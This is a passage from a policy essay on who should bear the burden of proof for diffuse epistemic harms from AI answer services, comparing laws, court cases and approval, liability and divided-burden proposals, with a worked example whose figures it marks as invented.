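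Tran also notes that insurers have begun to offer policies for losses from chatbot errors. They can price these policies because the victim and the amount lost are fairly easy to identify. Harms that are complex, gradual and spread across society are much harder to insure, as climate change has shown.

The table compares these laws and bills. The entries for the three bills are provisional, since Congress may change them.

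| Law or bill | Who supplies the evidence? | Who loses if it falls short? | What happens meanwhile? | Does it cover diffuse epistemic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The company | The authority, once the company has certified the system | Sale waits only for certification | Rarely |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The company | The Commission, though a serious concern is enough | Sale continues | Mainly deliberate manipulation |
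| Digital Services Act | The company, auditors and researchers | The Commission | The service continues | Yes, where it affects civic discourse |
| Product Liability Directive | The claimant, then the company if a court orders it | The claimant, unless a presumption applies | Sale continues | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | The company | The state | Sale continues | No |
| FTC powers | The FTC, using company records | The FTC | Sale continues | Only if it adds up to substantial injury |
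| MONITOR Act (bill) | Probably the company | Probably the company | Release waits | Unlikely |
| FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts (bills) | The company and government evaluators | Probably the regulator | Release continues unless the regulator blocks it | Unlikely |

### Suing over a diffuse harm in the United States

When an AI error has an identifiable victim, existing law sometimes provides a remedy. Li and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

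A person with a diffuse harm may be unable to sue in American federal court, because standing requires a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could seek damages for the false alerts, because the agency had sent their misleading reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the agency's files. An AI user who checks information less than she used to, but can't point to anything she has lost as a result, is in much the same position as the second group.

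The injury can be small. If a user paid $20 for a useless supplement because an AI assistant recommended it, her lost money is a concrete injury. But she would then be suing over the supplement, and the court would not consider what had happened to everyone else's habits.

If people stop sending corrections to a newspaper, its readers cannot easily sue over the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users argued that government pressure on platforms had deprived them of other people's posts. The Supreme Court called this theory of standing "startlingly broad" and required a specific connection to a particular speaker. Someone who sued because society had become less well informed would have an even weaker connection.

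State courts can set looser rules on standing, but the claimant must still prove causation, which she cannot do if the product made the difference in only about 3 per cent of cases like hers. California's courts solved a related problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed cancer after their mothers took the hormone DES during pregnancy, but they could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from several manufacturers in proportion to market share. That approach could divide responsibility among five rival assistants, but it would not show that assistants were responsible for the harm. The women in *Sindell* also had a diagnosed illness.

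A public authority avoids some of these obstacles. A state attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of consumer law without finding an injured person to testify. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in such a case, after finding that it had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

### What the social media trials changed

The New Mexico verdict came a day before the Los Angeles verdict for the young woman who had sued Meta and Google. For years, the companies could answer such claims by pointing to mixed research on social media and mental health. The lawsuits gave the claimants access to the companies' internal evidence through discovery, the stage of an American case in which each side can demand the other's documents.

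One such document concerned a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. According to court filings that Reuters reported on in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The company says the study's method was flawed, and a one-week study can measure only the short-term effect of stopping. But outside researchers didn't know about the study, so they could not judge its method.

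Discovery also shifted the argument to the companies' conduct. A jury deciding whether a company was negligent can consider what its staff knew, what warnings they gave and which designs the managers chose anyway. Internal messages can provide evidence of all three even while scientists disagree about the average effect on teenagers. The claimant in Los Angeles still had to persuade the jury that the platforms had harmed her in particular, and neither verdict measured the harm to a whole generation.

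In August 2026, Meta agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement of litigation over harm to young users, subject to court approval. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that the settlement includes default time limits for American teenagers and restrictions on late-night use. The lawsuits achieved design changes that Congress had not required, but they took many years, and the products remained available during that time.

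This route would be difficult for people with a diffuse epistemic harm. A claimant normally reaches discovery only if the court accepts that she has described an injury the law recognises. The young woman in Los Angeles could describe depression and anxiety, but a man who no longer checks what he reads may not know that anything has changed.

Discovery also reveals only what a company has written down. Meta's research on its users' well-being became evidence against the company, which gives AI companies another reason not to run such studies unless a law requires it.

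The settlement leaves open who will find out whether the new limits work. Boutopoulou points out that independent researchers need platform data to do this, and that the data has become harder to get. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts.

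## What arrangements have been proposed for AI, and how would they treat one product?

Proposals for allocating the burden of proof for AI fall into three families. One would make developers show that a system is safe before they release it. Another would let them release it but make them pay for any harm that someone proves. The third would divide the burden. Developers would have to help produce evidence while the product is on sale, and regulators would need less proof for a mild measure than for a severe one. Most of these proposals were written with weapons, accidents or discrimination in mind, so they may not suit a harm that is slow and thinly spread.

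### Showing safety before release

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that they keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The idea comes partly from nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. One of the paper's illustrative limits for AI is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI-enabled misinformation seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions. Developers would support their case with tests of the model's behaviour, studies of its inner workings and records of its training.

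A developer could present that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and six British industries have used it, according to *Safety Cases* (2024). For an AI answer service, the main claim might be that a year's use lowers people's ability to check information by no more than 0.03 standard deviations. Narrower claims would support it, for example that a trial found no larger drop and that the company would notice if users stopped opening sources. A reviewer could see which claim lacked evidence. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers don't yet judge acceptable risk consistently. Without a common limit, each company could choose one that its product meets.

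Other proposals would create an agency that could refuse to approve a product. Andrew Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), argued that nobody should sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency agreed that they were safe and effective for their intended use, because developers often cannot predict or explain a machine-learning system's failures. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities, and its engineers could only guess why.

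Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would make developers prove that a high-risk system is accurate, secure and not manipulative, among other things. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices. They also give a good reason to act before a product becomes popular. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika and then ChatGPT, and many people who had come to rely on them were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but that it could have avoided choosing between harming users and tolerating a violation if the companies had needed a licence first.

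The blog post *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that a model shouldn't be treated as safe just because outside testers found nothing wrong, since they have less money and access than the developer and may lack good enough tests. These limits also apply to testing for epistemic harms. The post's other main argument, that AI could permanently destroy or disempower humanity, gives much less support to requiring approval for a service that might weaken people's habit of checking claims.

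### Can a developer prove that a diffuse harm is absent?

Critics of approval can reply that no developer could meet the burden. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a democracy. Direct experience would not help either, because by the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 comparable releases without a threat to democratic institutions to show that such threats follow fewer than 1 in 10,000 releases.

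A regulator could instead ask for proof about something measurable, but Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation works best on harms that people can count and can obscure other harms. An answer service might pass every accuracy test while its users slowly lost the habit of checking its answers, and its approval would then reassure them. Kaminski also warns that technical standards can hide political choices. The limit of 0.03 standard deviations, for example, depends on someone's decision that a loss of 0.029 is acceptable.

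Supporters of approval have two replies. The first is that companies produce evidence when they need it to sell. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This is a good answer for effects that a trial can detect within a year or two, but a poor one for effects that take ten years or fall on people who never use the product. The institute also acknowledges in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and that companies could capture the agency.

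The second reply is to accept rougher limits. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, extended their proposal from deliberate misuse to the cumulative effects of AI, including misinformation. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds, with safety margins and qualitative judgements where numbers are weak. This partly answers Kaminski, because a regulator could consider harms that nobody has counted. But it would give the regulator more discretion, which is dangerous when the product is a source of information.

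A legislature could also change what the company has to prove. Ravi Iyer, a technology psychologist who used to work at Meta, told British MPs in June 2026 that the law should presume social media platforms harmful to children until they remove certain design features, such as infinite scroll (Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design*). A company can show that its product lacks a feature far more easily than it can show that the product is harmless. But for AI answer services, there is little evidence against particular features, except in a few cases such as flattery.

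### Acting only on proven harm

The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the freedom to release a product without asking first "permissionless innovation". Its defenders emphasise the harm that delay would do. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a general model could do more damage than holding back a medicine, because the model might have helped with medical scans, drug discovery and cybersecurity. It adds that large companies can pay for lawyers and survive long waits, while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* also opposes licensing.

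Some in this camp would allow new rules once there is better evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to wait until they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). This comparison is sensible, because if people who use an answer service would otherwise have believed the first result of a web search, the service may not have reduced how much they check at all. But governments will not learn this by waiting unless somebody makes the comparison.

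Liability is supposed to protect people in the meantime. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes strict liability for advanced AI, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if it took reasonable care, as someone who keeps a tiger must. Weil would add punitive damages when a small accident shows that the developer risked a disaster too large for anyone to insure. With 1,000 such near misses for every disaster, punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times larger than the maximum insurable loss, but with only ten, they can cover one only ten times larger.

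Weil admits that liability deals badly with structural harms and long chains of causes. He writes that nobody could sue over misinformation or election interference by AI, so other policies would be needed. He doubts that these risks are large, and the experiment in which eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed political views gives his view some support. For uninsurable disasters, he would consider approval as a backstop if near misses proved rare. A slow loss of checking habits may produce no near misses, since no single event reveals it.

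Catherine Sharkey, another law professor, values lawsuits partly for the information they bring out. As The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains, she thinks approval before sale suits AI badly because the products keep changing and regulators know little about their risks at the start. When a regulator has approved a product, she would let a lawsuit proceed if it revealed a risk the regulator had not considered. This could work well for a patient misdiagnosed by a medical device, but much less well for someone whose only loss is the habit of checking.

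### Dividing the burden

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, for example by banning a particular use. Process rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. The researchers argue that ignorance of the risks can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence.

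Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and regular reports on a system's effects after release. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU had required the reports on effects. None of the seven let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. They particularly want documents that outsiders can examine, because lawyers otherwise advise companies not to write down dangers, since a claimant could later use the record against them.

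Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that paperwork burdens developers. They answer that leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments and staged releases. The second is that reports will lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it consumes.

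A more serious problem than either objection is that companies may produce reports with little in them, as several have under Europe's Digital Services Act, and that nothing will happen as a result. The 15 goals apply to every kind of risk, so they don't specify what a company should measure, which is the hardest part for epistemic harm.

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) propose a system of "minimum viable evidence", in which policymakers and researchers would decide how much evidence of a possible harm is enough to start testing remedies. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers often need causal proof of a harm before anyone lets them test a safer design. Orben and Matias would study the harm and the remedies in parallel. Less evidence would be needed to start if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its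 own safety tests.

Meeting the threshold is grounds for a test, but it does not prove that the product is harmful or justify a ban. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set the threshold. Orben and Matias also want public registers of harms, similar to those for car crashes. Registers suit injuries that people notice, but few people will report a claim they failed to check. Their idea of a public list of possible harms that would matter greatly if real suits diffuse harms better, and Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* develops it. Researchers could use the list to choose what to study, and a harm would move up, down or off it as evidence arrived.

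The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) argued in *Beyond the Individual* that AI can harm society in ways that individual injuries do not capture. Borrowing from environmental law, she proposed public monitoring of AI's effects, and rights to information and access to the courts that do not depend on showing an individual injury. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, would require developers that keep their methods secret to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. Developers that register their methods with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. This would discourage secrecy, but a secretive company could end up liable for any bad trend in public knowledge, since it could hardly prove that its model played no part.

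Acting early on thin evidence also has risks, because experts may disagree about what the evidence means. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, found that professional science organisations had reached different conclusions and made different recommendations about social media and adolescent mental health. A panel's threshold could therefore depend on its members. The risk is smaller if the panel can order only a test of a remedy, because a test produces evidence and a company can easily undo it.

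### How a divided burden could work

One procedure could combine these ideas with the gradual release that some economists recommend. Before the product went on sale, a public body would choose a few indicators, such as how many doubtful claims people check and how often they recognise an invented news story, and measure them in the population. It would also decide then how large a change matters, because once the results were in, the company and its critics would each argue for the threshold that suited them.

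The company would then release the product in stages, choosing by lottery which towns got it first. The towns still waiting would be an imperfect comparison group, because people there would read what users elsewhere write.

Independent researchers would test people in both groups and have secure access to the company's usage data. The company would fund the research through a levy, but neither it nor the government would choose the researchers. The tests would measure what the usage data cannot show, such as whether people can judge a claim without the product's help.

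If the company withheld data, the regulator could presume the worst result that existing studies had not ruled out, until the company handed the data over. A company that cooperated would face no such presumption, even if the results were inconclusive. The regulator would then be penalising the company for withholding data, which it can stop doing, rather than for not knowing something that everyone else may not know either.

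Modest evidence of harm would trigger a trial of a reversible remedy, such as showing sources before the answer or letting users hide the answer until they have tried the question. A lottery would again decide which towns received the remedy. The regulator would need much stronger evidence to make the company withdraw the product.

Finally, the law would set a date for review. The American permission for leaded petrol had no such date. Permission for a full release would lapse on that date if the company had not supported the research. Remedies would also lapse unless the trials showed that they worked.

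### One answer service under three sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to add its AI answer service to a messaging app with 500 million users. In a three-month trial, 5,000 people used the service and 5,000 did not. The users' checking scores ended 0.02 standard deviations lower, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.02. The company cannot rule out a loss greater than 0.03, the largest the law accepts, and a regulator cannot show any loss.

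All the figures in this example are invented. The service is worth $20 a year to each user, or $10 billion a year in total. It may be harmless, but if it is harmful, each year of use lowers scores by another 0.02 standard deviations. The damage is then $4 billion in the first year and grows by $4 billion each year, reaching $40 billion in the tenth. A harmful service would therefore do more good than harm in each of its first two years.

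Under **approval first**, the service is not on sale in year one, and the company pays $20 million for a two-year trial with 17,400 people in each group. If the service is harmless, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a loss of 0.03. If it is harmful, the users' scores will be 0.04 lower by the end and the service will almost certainly fail the trial. The regulator decides during year three, and an approved service goes on sale in year four. By then, potential users have missed $30 billion of benefits. By year ten, the company has either kept selling an old model or asked the regulator to approve many new ones. The main risk is a false positive. In the United States, a court would probably also overturn a refusal based on the service's answers.

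**Release until someone proves harm.** Everyone has the service in year one, and the company can truthfully advertise that its trial found no significant harm. Universities and public funders have to pay for any further research. In year three a few people sue over bad tax advice, and some win. If the service is harmful, its annual harm by then exceeds its benefits, but no court case concerns that harm. By year ten scores have fallen by 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with about 400 people per group could detect a loss that large, if researchers could find 400 otherwise similar people who had never used the service. The main risk is a false negative, and some of the resulting harm falls on people who never used the service.

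Under a **divided burden**, a random tenth of users, chosen by town, get the service for the first three months so the company can fix any obvious faults. It then goes to everyone except 2 per cent, who wait until the review at the end of year three. The waiting costs people $2.8 billion in lost benefits if the service is harmless.

At the end of year one, researchers test 100 people in each of 1,600 towns, 800 that had the service from the start and 800 that are still waiting for it. The tests cost the company $8 million. A measured loss of more than 0.01 standard deviations triggers a trial of the remedy. If people within a town are about as alike as in the earlier calculations, a harmful service has about a 92 per cent chance of triggering the trial and a harmless one about 8 per cent. A false alarm does little harm, because the inconvenience of the remedy is worth only $1 a year to each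 user.

In year two, half the towns try the remedy. Suppose it stops further decline. The company then adopts it everywhere in year three, and the review confirms it. In year ten the annual damage is still $6 billion because the remedy does not restore what people had already lost, but that is well below the benefits.

| | Approval first | Release until someone proves harm | Divided burden |
|---|---|---|---|
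| Year one | Off sale during a trial | On sale to everyone | On sale to a tenth, then to 98 per cent |
| Year three | The regulator decides | On sale, with no comparison group | The regulator reviews the results |
| Year ten | On sale only if it passed | On sale | On sale, with the remedy if harmful |
| Who pays for the evidence? | The company | Universities, public funders and claimants | The company, through a levy |
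| Ten-year total if harmless | Gain of $70 billion, or nothing if the trial fails | Gain of $100 billion | Gain of about $97 billion |
| Ten-year total if harmful | Nothing gained or lost | Loss of $120 billion | Gain of about $35 billion |
| Main error risked | Withholding a harmless service | Leaving a harmful service unchanged | Missing a harm that the indicators do not cover |

On these figures, approval has a better expected result than free release only if the probability of harm is above about 27 per cent. A faster harm would lower that threshold, and a slower approval process would raise it.

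The divided burden does well here largely because the example includes a cheap remedy that works. If no remedy worked and the regulator withdrew the service after three years, the benefits and the damage would roughly cancel out, not counting any lasting damage. If people in the waiting towns used a rival service with the same effect, the comparison would show no difference and the harm would continue. The same would happen if the service made people's ideas more alike without harming their checking, and nobody had chosen an indicator for that.

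The results also change if all 500 million people are already using the service when the law takes effect. Under an approval requirement, regulators would then have to withdraw the service or let it stay during the review, which is the choice Malgieri and Pasquale wanted them to avoid. Under a divided burden, the best comparison group would be lost, but remedies could still be tested on randomly chosen towns, since that requires only two versions of the service.
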